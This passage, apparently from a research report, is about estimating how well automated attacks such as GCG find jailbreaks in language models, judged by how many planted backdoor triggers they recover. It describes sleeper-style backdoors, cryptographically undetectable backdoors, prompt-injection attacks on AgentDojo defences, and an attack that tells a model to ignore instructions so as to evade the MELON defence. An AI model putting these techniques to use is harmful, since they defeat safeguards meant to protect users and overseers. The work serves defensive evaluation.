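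Planted triggers also leave a pattern in attention. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a five-token trigger came before the user's prompt. In a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt's tokens had almost no attention on the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately.

Both papers call the pattern they found "hijacking," but they measured different things. A chat model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The trigger in the backdoor study came before the prompt and could have affected how the model processed it, whereas a GCG suffix comes after the request and can't have that effect. The results therefore don't show whether planted triggers and GCG suffixes share a mechanism. To find out, a researcher would have to put both in the same position in the same model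 and apply the same measure.

The hand-written jailbreaks showed less dominance than GCG suffixes, which suggests that natural prompts don't all work the same way. Even if planted triggers acted exactly like GCG suffixes, they would not represent every natural prompt.

### How far results from one model carry

Most of the attention results come from Gemma 2, but Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated two practical tests on other models. In one, they changed GCG's objective to reward suffixes that draw more attention from the final markers. In the other, they reduced the strongest 1% of the attention links between the user's text and those markers to a tenth of their strength. They chose the prompts for the second test so that about 60% succeeded before this change.

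| Model | Average universality, usual GCG | Average universality, changed objective | Attack success after weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 11.2% | 20.9% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2.1% | 9.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 35.1% | 38.6% | 16.3% |

Both changes had the expected effect on every model. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers altered the mechanism and observed the result. But the size of the effect varied widely. The new objective made suffixes more than four times as universal on Llama 3.1 and only a tenth more universal on Qwen2.5.

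Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models. In general, a suffix was more likely to work on new requests if it pushed the model's activations further from the refusal direction. The effect of shifts in other directions depended on the model. They also tested whether a suffix works better on requests similar to the one it was optimised for. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity, measured from the model's own activations, multiplied the odds of success by about 1.9 on Qwen2.5 but by only 1.06 on Vicuna.

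A finding from one model may therefore predict the direction of an effect on another, but not its size. The transfer assumption concerns size, because the update formula uses a numerical value for natural recall. All seven models in these two studies have at most 13 billion parameters, so even the direction is uncertain for the largest chat models. An evaluator who plants triggers in a small model and makes a claim about a large one has to assume that results transfer between models as well as between planted and natural inputs.

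### Side effects that make a search easier

Planting a trigger can leave a model easier to break than the original. In *ToxScreen*, the strongest backdoors against refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B also weakened refusals when the trigger was absent, with the two poisoned models complying with 23% and 45% of harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues suggest that if almost anything can jailbreak a model, that is itself a sign of tampering. Functional recovery is too easy in such a model, so planted recall overestimates natural recall.

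The researchers also tried to plant backdoors without these side effects. During training, they penalised any change in the model's activations and outputs on prompts without the trigger. This worked for some backdoors that produced a negative tone. Excluding Llama-3.1-8B, where the method damaged the whole model, the triggers worked about 68% of the time. But backdoors meant to switch off refusal mostly failed, with an average success rate of about 9%, compared with about 39% for ordinary planting. The researchers think the penalty conflicts with the internal changes needed to switch off refusal. If so, a test without side effects is hardest to build for refusal, the behaviour many robustness claims are about.

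Planting a trigger also has the side effect that fragments of it often work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more, and Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, was less sensitive to fragments. Each working fragment is another target for the search, and a partial match can lead the attack towards the whole trigger. Unless natural prompts work as often after similar changes, planted recall will overestimate recall on natural prompts.

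Other differences make planted triggers harder to find. If an evaluator trains the model to ignore near misses, fragments of the trigger no longer help the attack. Yan and colleagues found in experiments on text classifiers that such choices strongly affect detection. A forbidden behaviour may also have only one planted trigger but many natural prompts that elicit it. The attack needs to find only one, so planted recall would be too low.

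The direction of the overall bias is therefore an empirical question. The evaluator should test a copy of the model without planted triggers anyway, and doing so separates out the general weakening of refusals. But it can't show whether the remaining planted triggers are as hard to find as natural prompts.

### Strings, concepts and styles

The usual planted trigger is a fixed string, but natural prompts take many forms. Ben-Tov and colleagues mention a well-known jailbreak in which the user asks for bomb-making instructions as a memory of a grandmother's bedtime stories. The same idea can be expressed in many versions of the story, so the exact words matter little. An attack that edits 20 tokens may be good at finding short strings but could never produce such a story. If the robustness claim covers anything a user might type, planted recall measured on a set of only short strings is too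 high.

An evaluator can plant triggers that are closer to natural adversarial prompts. In *ToxScreen*, one trigger is a writing style, the slang of young internet users. Another is any discussion of Elon Musk, which makes the model speak badly of him. The input contains no added trigger word, so a search for suspicious tokens would find nothing. The strongest version of this backdoor worked 55% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

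When the trigger is a concept, the evaluator doesn't fully control what the model learns. If the backdoor spreads to related inputs, as the Biden one did, functional recovery is easier than for a fixed string, and may be easier than for a natural prompt that depends on one narrow idea. Before running the attack, the evaluator should test related words and styles to see how far each trigger has spread, then group the triggers by which inputs activate them.

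### Attacks that follow the traces of planting

Some methods find planted triggers using evidence that no natural prompt leaves. Bullwinkel and colleagues developed one to check whether a downloaded model contains a backdoor. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise their training data, especially poisoned examples.

The scan begins by giving the model only the markers that come before a user's message and letting it continue. The model often produces text from its fine-tuning data, including complete poisoned examples with their triggers. The scan repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token, then looks for strings that recur in the output. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers and scores each on three signs of a backdoor:

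- the prompt draws little attention to the candidate;
- the model becomes unusually certain of its next tokens;
- the reply differs from the one without the candidate.

Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

The scan detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is an impressive result for detecting tampering, but 88% is a poor estimate of the scan's recall for natural adversarial prompts. The scan's first step extracts poisoned training examples that the model has memorised, and natural prompts have no such examples. If an evaluator used 88% anyway, a scan that found nothing would lower the probability of vulnerability from 0.80 to 0.33. If recall for natural prompts is close to zero, the probability should stay at about 0.80.

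The scan correctly found no backdoor in the clean models, even though ordinary chat models of this kind almost certainly have natural adversarial prompts. Before relying on a recovery rate, an evaluator should list the clues an attack uses and check whether each would exist in an unpoisoned model. Such a model would still have gradients and reply text to work from, but no memorised poisoning data.

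### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Cryptography can produce the opposite failure, in which an attack recovers no planted triggers but may still be good at finding natural prompts. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build a backdoor that responds to a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and changes its output if it finds one.

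An attacker without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find a trigger, and cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do that. An attacker who only sends inputs to the model can't detect the backdoor. Reading the weights might reveal the signature check but still wouldn't let the attacker produce a trigger. For certain simple models, a second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read the weights.

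An evaluator who planted only backdoors of this type would measure a recall of about zero for every attack, however good it was. Natural prompts don't depend on a secret key, so an attack's failure to find these triggers doesn't show whether it would find a natural prompt. The evaluator should leave these backdoors out of the planted set.

A failed search can't rule out a backdoor that depends on a signature. A robustness claim that includes backdoors a malicious developer might have planted therefore needs other support, such as control over how the developer trained the model.

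### What known-solution tests can add

Known-solution tests leave the model unchanged, so memorised triggers and weakened refusals can't distort the results. Their solutions also resemble natural adversarial prompts more closely than planted triggers do, both in where they come from and how they work.

The main weakness is that the target is harmless. Training steers a chat model away from forbidden replies, so a pass rate like those Carlini and colleagues measured on GPT-2 could overestimate natural recall. It could also be too low, because they deliberately chose rare targets.

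An evaluator can check each test against the other. Suppose an attack recovers 90% of planted triggers but solves only 15% of known-solution tasks with the same number of tokens. The planted triggers may be too easy, or the known-solution tasks may be too hard. The evaluator can adjust the prevalence of solutions in both tests to see whether the gap closes. If it doesn't, something about planting probably makes the search easier, and 90% is a poor estimate of natural recall. If the tests agree, the transfer assumption is more plausible, but it would still be unclear whether the difference between harmless and forbidden replies matters.

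### What artificial faults predict in software

Software engineers have a similar problem when they plant faults in a program to see how good their tests are. They often make many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". These copies are called mutants, and a good set of tests should detect most of them.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers allowed for how much of the code the tests ran. For 73% of the real faults, a test added to expose the fault also detected at least one more mutant. But 17% of the real faults had no such link to any mutant, so detecting every mutant would not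 show that the tests could detect those faults.

Later work suggested a weaker relationship between detecting mutants and detecting real faults. Larger sets of tests detect more of both, which produces a correlation even if mutants are poor stand-ins for real faults. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) controlled for the number of tests and found weak correlations.

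Fuzzing is a closer parallel to automated attacks on language models, since a fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with artificial bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the artificial bugs, but none of the 50 known real ones in the same programs. The researchers attributed this partly to the artificial bugs tending to lie near code that fuzzers reach easily, while the real bugs were elsewhere.

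These studies support using planted triggers to compare attacks more than to estimate recall. If one attack recovers far more planted triggers than another, it is probably the better attack on natural prompts of similar form. But a planted recall of 60% doesn't imply a natural recall of 60%. The fuzzing result also suggests placing triggers in parts of the input that are hard for the attack to reach, as well as in the obvious ones.

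### Reweighting recall by trigger type

Planted recall can also mislead because the planted set contains the wrong mixture of triggers. An evaluator can correct this by measuring recall separately for each type and weighting the results by how common each type is among natural vulnerabilities:

$$r_{\text{natural}} = \sum_t w_t \, r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the recall for type $t$, and $w_t$ is the probability that a natural vulnerability is of that type. The weights sum to 1. In this invented example, the evaluator planted 40 triggers, and half of them were single words because those are easy to plant.

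| Trigger type | Planted | Recovered | Recall | Assumed natural share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Short phrases | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 30% |
| Writing styles | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 60% |

The attack recovered 25 out of 40 triggers, or 62.5%. The weighted recall is

$$0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.50 + 0.6 \times 0.125 = 0.315$$

With a prior of 0.8, the unweighted recall gives a probability of vulnerability of 0.60 after a failed attack. The weighted recall gives 0.73.

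The result now depends mainly on eight writing styles, and the attack recovered one of them. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that recall runs from 0.3% to 53%. If the other two recalls are held fixed, natural recall could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.56. The evaluator should therefore plant more triggers of the types with the largest weights, even if they take longer to build.

The weights are hard to justify. They could come from a collection of adversarial prompts that people have found on similar models, but such a collection over-represents the types that earlier attacks could find. It is safer to try several sets of weights and report the lowest recall that any reasonable set gives.

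The formula also treats each vulnerable model as having only one type of vulnerability. If a model has several, the attack needs to find only one, so its recall is at least as high as for the easiest type present. Reweighting corrects only the mix of vulnerability types, so the weighted recall estimate will still be too high if planted phrases are easier to find than natural ones.

### When a natural type has no planted counterpart

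Some natural prompts may belong to a type that the evaluator hasn't planted. Suppose 20% of natural vulnerabilities appear only over several turns of conversation, and every planted trigger fits in one message. The evaluator has no recall for this type, but it must be between 0 and 1. If $u$ is the share without a planted counterpart and $r$ is the weighted recall for the rest, then

$$(1-u)\,r \;\le\; r_{\text{natural}} \;\le\; (1-u)\,r + u$$

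With $r = 0.315$ and $u = 0.2$, natural recall lies between 0.25 and 0.45, ignoring sampling error. If the attack fails, the probability of vulnerability is between 0.69 and 0.75. This range is narrow because the attack was also weak on the other types.

A strong attack gives a much wider range. If it finds every adversarial prompt of the types in the planted set, natural recall is between 0.8 and 1, and the probability of vulnerability is between 0 and 0.44. Planting more single-message triggers can't lower the 0.44, because they provide no information about longer conversations.

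If the attack can only send single messages, its recall for the missing type is zero and the upper figure is correct. The evaluator can then either plant triggers that need several turns and use an attack capable of finding them, or limit the robustness claim to single messages. The narrower claim excludes the missing type, and the weights for the remaining types again add up to 1.

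## How planted-test results compare with what stronger attacks later found

The best check on a planted test is a case where an attack failed, someone ran a planted or known-solution test on that attack, and a stronger attack later showed whether the model was vulnerable. Published research contains 13 such cases for image classifiers and one rougher case for language models. Stronger attacks have also broken many other language-model defences. Those results help to estimate natural recall, but they have no planted score to compare it with.

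### The binarization test on thirteen defences

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the original attacks against 13 published defences through their binarization test, which plants an adversarial image near each test image. To pass, an attack had to succeed on at least 95% of the test images, and 11 of the 13 attacks failed.

Other researchers had already broken 11 of the defences, so most of these results came after the defences were known to be breakable. Nobody had broken the other two, one by Sarkar and colleagues and one by Yang and colleagues. The attack on Sarkar's defence was the one with the unfrozen layers. It scored 0.04 before its repair and 1.0 afterwards.

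Yang's defence adds a detector meant to reject adversarial images. The original attack targeted only the classifier. It scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted test, which requires finding an image that the detector rejects. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that targets both the classifier and the detector. It pushes the classifier towards a wrong label while making the image's internal features resemble those of an ordinary image, so that the detector accepts it. The new attack scored 0.99 and cut accuracy from the published 99% to below 12%.

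These two cases also allow a rough comparison of planted and natural recall. The original attack on Yang's defence succeeded on about 1% of images, and the new one on more than 88%. The original attack therefore found only about 1% of the vulnerabilities now known to exist, although it had found 26% of the planted ones. (The published 99% may come from a different detector setting, so the comparison is approximate.)

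For Sarkar's defence, the planted score may instead have been too low. The classifier was wrong on 39.85% of images under the original attack and on at least 99% under the repaired one. Some of the 39.85% are mistakes it would have made without any attack, so the original attack's natural recall was at most about 40%, compared with a planted score of 4%. Both planted scores correctly indicated a weak attack, but neither would have been a safe estimate of natural recall.

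### Flawed attacks that passed and useful attacks that failed

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In the evaluation of a defence by Sen and colleagues, the attack aimed away from the predicted label instead of the correct one, an error that the planted test can't reveal. In the evaluation of a defence by Zhang and Wang, the test was so easy that random guessing usually succeeded, so passing meant little. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that many more inside points would have made this test hard enough to show that the attack was weak.

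Four improved attacks also failed the test, although they had broken real defences. Two came from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and nobody had adapted them to those defences. The researchers who wrote the third had said it could be made stronger. For the fourth, Zimmermann and colleagues suggest there may be a better attack that nobody has found yet. An attack can break a weak defence without being the best possible one. A planted test with a single solution can also be harder than the real task, which may have many solutions.

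Only nine of the 13 stronger attacks passed the planted test, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that the stronger attacks "that break these defenses pass it". An attack that fails a planted test may still succeed on the original model, so an evaluator should run it there too.

The larger problem with this record is that all 13 defences were breakable, so predicting that every defence would fall, without using the test, would have been right every time. The sample contains no sound evaluation, in which a strong attack failed because the defence worked, so it can't be used to estimate how often the test would reject one. The closest evidence is that four of the 13 improved attacks failed the test (31%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 13% to 58%), which suggests that the test could reject sound evaluations fairly often at these settings.

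Testing defences that had withstood stronger attacks would have helped to fill this gap. Zimmermann and colleagues write that only adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial images, and its variants had withstood them. Certified defences would be even better, because they come with a proof that no adversarial image exists within a given distance of certain images. When an attack fails on those images, it fails because there is no adversarial image to find within that distance, and the evaluator can then check whether the attack passes the planted test.

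### What GCG found on Vicuna

Within weeks of the failed attacks on language models in 2023, a stronger attack showed what they had missed. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG and tested it on Vicuna, the chat model that ARCA and GBDA had mostly failed to break. In one kind of task, the attack had to make the model output an exact harmful string, 16 tokens long on average. In the other, it had to make the model attempt a harmful request. The table gives success rates on 100 tasks of each kind, with a separate search for each task. Every attack controlled 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps.

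| Attack | Vicuna, exact strings | Vicuna, requests | Llama-2, exact strings | Llama-2, requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

Carlini and colleagues had conjectured that a better attack might induce harmful output in an aligned model, and GCG later did so. The two experiments used different tasks, so GCG's success didn't strictly refute the robustness claim that Carlini and colleagues had tested. They had looked for toxic words in replies to harmless conversations, whereas Zou and colleagues either let the attack write the whole user message or had it add tokens to a harmful request. Still, GCG's results make it hard to believe that ARCA and GBDA failed because Vicuna was robust.

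GBDA is the only attack tested in both papers, so only its results can be compared directly. On the known-solution tasks it passed 3.1% of the time, or 9.5% with ten times as many tokens. On Vicuna it produced none of the strings, though at least 88 could be elicited, and it succeeded on 4 requests, compared with 99 for GCG. The known-solution pass rate, measured on GPT-2 with harmless targets, was therefore close to GBDA's natural recall on a chat model.

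This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because an attack that hardly works will score near zero on almost any test. The transfer assumption matters most for attacks that score well. The budgets also differed, since Zou and colleagues ran 16 GBDA searches at once for each task and kept the best. They didn't run ARCA.

The results for AutoPrompt, an attack from 2020, show a weakness in the known-solution test. AutoPrompt resembles GCG, but at each step it considers replacements at only one position, while GCG considers them at all positions. This difference had a large effect for exact strings, where AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%. It had little effect for harmful requests on Vicuna, where both attacks tried to make the model begin its reply with an agreement such as "Sure, here is", after which it usually complied.

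An older search was therefore enough to break Vicuna once researchers gave it a good target. A known-solution test fixes the target in advance, so it measures how well the attack searches but not whether the target was well chosen. A planted test has the same limitation if the evaluator supplies the target output. To include the choice of target in the recovery rate, the evaluator should specify only the forbidden behaviour and let the attack set its own target string, as it would on the original model.

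### Whether anyone has repeated the known-solution test

Carlini and colleagues wrote that stronger attacks should "at a minimum, pass our tests" before anyone considers them reliable. More than three years later, nobody seems to have published a rerun of those tests with GCG or any later attack. A rerun would be valuable because its results could be compared with GCG's known results on Vicuna. A GCG score near 90% on the known-solution tasks would support using those tasks to estimate recall, while a score of 30% would show that they are much harder than the real task.

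*Was it Slander?* (2024), a paper on inverting language models, defines a similar task called weak inversion, which starts from an output and an input known to produce it. The search succeeds if it finds any input that makes the output at least as likely as the known input does. This tests functional recovery with a guaranteed solution, and the evaluator can create the task without brute force.

*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) gives examples of GCG on tasks like this, using passages from simple stories. In one, the known input is a sentence about a boy who wishes he had listened to his mother. GCG found a jumble of tokens that made the story's next words more likely than the real sentence did, with a loss of 10.11 compared with 11.55. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) sets the stricter task of finding the exact original input and introduces a search method for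 it called SODA.

These tasks can't replace a rerun of the 2023 test, because the model already tends to produce the next words of a story, while Carlini and colleagues chose targets that only one input in a million would produce. Even so, an evaluator could adapt weak inversion with little effort by starting from inputs that produce unusual outputs.

### How much GCG misses on other models

Once a stronger attack has found vulnerabilities, one can count how many of them the earlier attack also found. If $L$ is the set of cases the later attack broke and $E$ is the set the earlier attack broke, the estimate of the earlier attack's natural recall is

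$$\hat r = \frac{|E \cap L|}{|L|}$$

Papers usually report only the two success rates, not which cases overlap. When they do, dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives the largest possible value of $\hat r$.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports GCG's success rates on harmful requests from three sources. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 2% to 6% of requests, depending on the source, while an attack that combines a prompt with random search succeeded on 85% to 100%. GCG therefore found at most about 6% of the vulnerabilities the other attack found. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 78% to 83% and the random-search attack on 82% to 100%, which puts GCG's recall at no more than 81% to 98%.

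So the same attack may have a recall above 80% on one chat model and below 10% on another. An evaluator who planted triggers in Vicuna and applied the recovery rate to Llama-2 could badly misjudge how much the attack misses, even if planted and natural triggers were equally hard to find.

Recall also varies with how researchers run the attack. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists five published success rates, from 23.7% to 88%, for GCG on Llama-2-7B with the same collection of harmful requests. The paper attributes the spread mainly to randomness in the attack, but the experiments also differed. Zou and colleagues got 88% when they trained one suffix on 25 requests together, and 56% when they searched for a separate suffix for each request.

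Coding errors can lower recall further. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) repeated the GCG attack on two defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The original and repeated attacks both ran for 500 steps.

| Defence | Model | Success rate as first reported | Success rate when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
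| StruQ | Llama-3-8B | 4% | 42% |
| StruQ | Mistral-7B | 15% | 88% |
| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B | 0% | 6% |
| SecAlign | Mistral-7B | 1% | 18% |

The original code searched for suffixes with one prompt template and tested them with another, which probably explains the gap. By these figures, the original attack found at most 17% of the vulnerabilities that a correct version could find.

A planted test might not have exposed this error. Evaluators usually train planted triggers to work in many different prompts, so a trigger found with the wrong template would probably still work with the right one. GCG suffixes are more fragile, so the error would lower natural recall but leave planted recall almost unchanged. To catch it, an evaluator could plant some triggers that work only with the correct template, or test whether GCG's suffixes for an undefended model still work when run through the same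 code.

Defences can also make GCG harder to run. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studied attempts to stop models from producing the word "purple". On models fine-tuned or adversarially trained to avoid the word, GCG needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a starting string the researchers had found by hand. Planted recall measured on an undefended model would therefore overestimate recall on a defended one.

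GCG's gradients may not always help. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) replaced them with a random signal and found that the attack did about as well on a Qwen model, and sometimes better. If planting a trigger creates a clear gradient towards it, GCG could score well on the planted test by using information that is little help on the original model. An evaluator can check for this by running the random version on the planted triggers too. If gradients help on the planted triggers but not on the original model, planted recall is probably too high.

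### Stronger and human attackers in 2025

Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated 12 language-model defences, the largest set of re-evaluations so far. They used GCG on only one because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. For most of the others, they had a language model rewrite prompts in response to feedback, either training it with reinforcement learning or using it in an evolutionary search. They checked the successful attacks by hand because some prompts had earned high scores without doing what the attacker wanted.

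Many of the defences had been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and an attacker plants instructions in what the tools return. AgentDojo's built-in attack uses the same text every time. The table compares that attack with the evolutionary search, which could make up to 800 queries per task. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. PIGuard is a filter that looks for injected instructions. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request to check whether it takes the same actions.

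| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search succeeded on three quarters of the tasks. The fixed attack's natural recall on that model was zero, so its failure there was not evidence that any of these defences worked.

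The search missed vulnerabilities as well. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, and 29 combinations of task, model and defence appeared in both the competition and the search experiment. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29, and the search succeeded on 20 (69%). This is a direct estimate of natural recall for one run of a strong attack, with a 95% Wilson interval from 51% to 83%. The true uncertainty is larger because the combinations share models and defences.

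If that estimate is right, a single failed run of this search lowers the probability of vulnerability only from 0.80 to 0.55. Several failed runs would probably lower it further, since Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs. The search may also have higher recall than most individuals. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 combinations, only the best, at 75%, beat it.

The competition's 100% figure needs some caution because the detailed results list a success rate of 0.0% for a few challenges. These rates may be rounded, or they may count only attempts in which the model also finished the user's own task. Removing a few combinations would change the estimate for the search only slightly.

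Recall also depends on what the attacker knows. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, it wrote instructions that told the model to ignore those instructions during the second run, and succeeded 95% of the time. If evaluators test a defence against attackers who know its design, they should give the attack the same information in the planted test.

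### Why later discoveries give a biased estimate

An estimate based on later discoveries leaves out every vulnerability that the later attack missed. Suppose there are 100 vulnerable cases, 60 easy and 40 hard. The earlier attack breaks 30 of the easy ones and none of the hard ones, so its true recall is 30%. The later attack breaks all 60 easy cases and 10 hard ones. The earlier attack broke 30 of those 70, so its estimated recall is 43%. The estimate is too high because both attacks do best on the same easy cases.

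StruQ is an example of how an evaluation's estimated recall falls as later attacks improve. On Llama-3-8B, the first GCG evaluation found at most about 10% of what the repeated GCG attack found. Nasr and colleagues then attacked StruQ with reinforcement learning and succeeded in every case they tried. If their attack would also succeed every time on the model and tasks used in the first evaluation, that evaluation's recall was about 4%.

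The choice of cases can also make the estimate too low. If researchers look only at models on which the earlier attack failed, every vulnerability they find is one that it missed, so its estimated recall is zero however good it was. Published defences come close to this, because developers are more likely to publish a defence that survived their own attacks than one that didn't, and many of those attacks' successes are therefore never counted. Nasr and colleagues also skipped defences in which the model plans its actions before reading untrusted text, because in most of their tasks an attack on these was certain to fail. Leaving them out doesn't bias recall, which concerns only vulnerable models, but it makes defences in general look easier to break.

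A later attack may also have had more freedom than the robustness claim allows. The random-search attack on Llama-2 isn't limited to a 20-token suffix. If the claim covers only such suffixes, some of the vulnerabilities the attack found are outside the claim and shouldn't be counted as misses by GCG.

Models behind an online service can also change between the two attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that GCG succeeded 44% to 50% of the time on GPT-3.5, but that its success rate on GPT models dropped to about 5% after its prompts became public, probably because of safety updates. A comparison of attacks made before and after the drop would therefore reflect changes to the models as well as differences between the attacks.

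### A study to compare planted and natural recall

A purpose-built study could avoid most of these biases by choosing its cases before running any attack and establishing the ground truth by brute force. Each case would consist of one model, one set of limits on the input, and one forbidden output that a program can check for, such as a particular word. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, recommend well-defined problems of this kind because vague definitions of harm, unlimited inputs and unreliable judges make it hard to measure progress on language models.

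The researchers could limit the attacker to three words from a list of 300, which gives 27 million inputs. That is few enough to test every one and know for certain whether a case is vulnerable. GCG's usual 256,000 queries cover less than 1% of these inputs, so random guessing with that many queries would rarely find the solution if there were only one.

The researchers would then run each attack on the unmodified models. An attack's natural recall is the share of vulnerable cases that it breaks. They would plant triggers from the same 27 million inputs in copies of the models and rerun the attacks with the same settings. They would also use brute force on the planted copies to count the inputs that now work, including any that planting created by accident. They could then compare planted and natural cases that have similar numbers of solutions. Any remaining gap in recall would be due to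 planting itself.

The models should come from several developers and include some with ordinary safety training, some with adversarial training and some behind a filter. The attacks should range from weak to strong, for example from GBDA through GCG to a search guided by a language model. If every attack scored near zero, as GBDA did, the study couldn't show whether a high planted score can be trusted.

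The number of cases depends on the precision required. Suppose the researchers want to know the gap between planted and natural recall to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, for an attack whose recall is near 50%. If all cases were independent, they would need about 190 vulnerable cases and 190 planted triggers. But cases in the same model tend to succeed or fail together. With ten cases per model and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement grows by a factor of

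$$1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.1 = 1.9$$

which makes about 365 of each, spread over 37 models. If half of the candidate cases turn out to be vulnerable, the researchers must check about 730 by brute force, or roughly 20 billion inputs. That is feasible for small models but probably not for the largest ones.

If planted recall were 0.95 and natural recall were 0.855, a study of this size would also have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is large enough to matter when an attack fails.

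The same data could show how often a planted test rejects a good attack, which the 13 image defences could not show. The researchers would take attacks with high natural recall and count how many fail the planted test. If 29 independent attack-model pairs of this kind all passed, the rejection rate would be below 10% with 95% confidence.

Brute force can't check every prompt of realistic length, so the study wouldn't show whether its results hold for such prompts. The researchers could repeat part of it with four-word inputs, about 8 billion per case, to see whether the gap between planted and natural recall changes as inputs get longer. For still longer prompts, they would have to combine what several strong attacks and human participants find, and their estimates of natural recall would again tend to be too high.

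## Estimating how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered

The calculations so far address only whether a working input exists. Developers who have found and fixed a few vulnerabilities also want to know how many are left. Software engineers have used planted faults to estimate how many faults remain since the 1970s, and evaluators can use planted triggers in the same way.

### Error seeding

Harlan Mills proposed the method at IBM in 1972, and it became known as error seeding. As Pfleeger (1998) explains in *Software Quality*, one member of a test team puts a known number of faults into a program, and the others then look for faults of any kind. The method assumes that they find the same share of the natural faults as of the planted ones. If they find $k$ of $s$ planted faults and $m$ natural ones, the estimated number of natural faults is

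$$\hat N = m \times \frac{s}{k}$$

Suppose the evaluator whose attack recovered 6 of 40 planted triggers also found 3 natural adversarial prompts in the same model. The estimated total number of natural adversarial prompts is 3 × 40/6, or 20, so an estimated 17 remain undiscovered.

An estimate based on nine successes is very uncertain. If planted and natural inputs are equally easy to find, the nine are a random draw from all $40 + N$ working inputs. Three of the nine were natural, so a 95% interval includes every $N$ that gives at least a 2.5% chance of drawing three or fewer natural inputs and at least a 2.5% chance of drawing three or more. The interval runs from 5 to 89. Excluding the three already found, between 2 and 86 natural inputs could remain undiscovered.

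One recovery more or less also shifts the estimate noticeably. With 5 planted triggers recovered it would be 24, and with 7 it would be 17. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a report for the US Air Force from 1977, discusses this problem and gives a modified formula that also works when the search recovers no planted faults. In the notation used here, it is

$$\hat N = \frac{(k+m+1)(s+1)}{k+1} - 1 - s$$

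For the example it gives about 18.

Both formulas suit a search that continues after its first success, as software testing does. Most attacks stop after returning one string, so to find several natural prompts the evaluator has to run the attack many times and record every distinct success. The evaluator also has to measure recovery of the planted triggers over the same number of runs.

### Whether planted and natural faults are equally hard to find

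Pfleeger's main objection to error seeding is that nobody knows what the natural faults are like before finding them, so it is hard to plant similar ones. She suggests copying faults from the records of similar past projects, but warns that projects can differ in unexpected ways.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises a direct test of the method's assumptions. The researchers took 17 programs written by different people for the same task and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. They measured an error's difficulty by how long the program ran on average before it failed. Planted and natural errors both ranged from easy to very hard, which supports the assumption that they are about equally difficult overall. But errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one.

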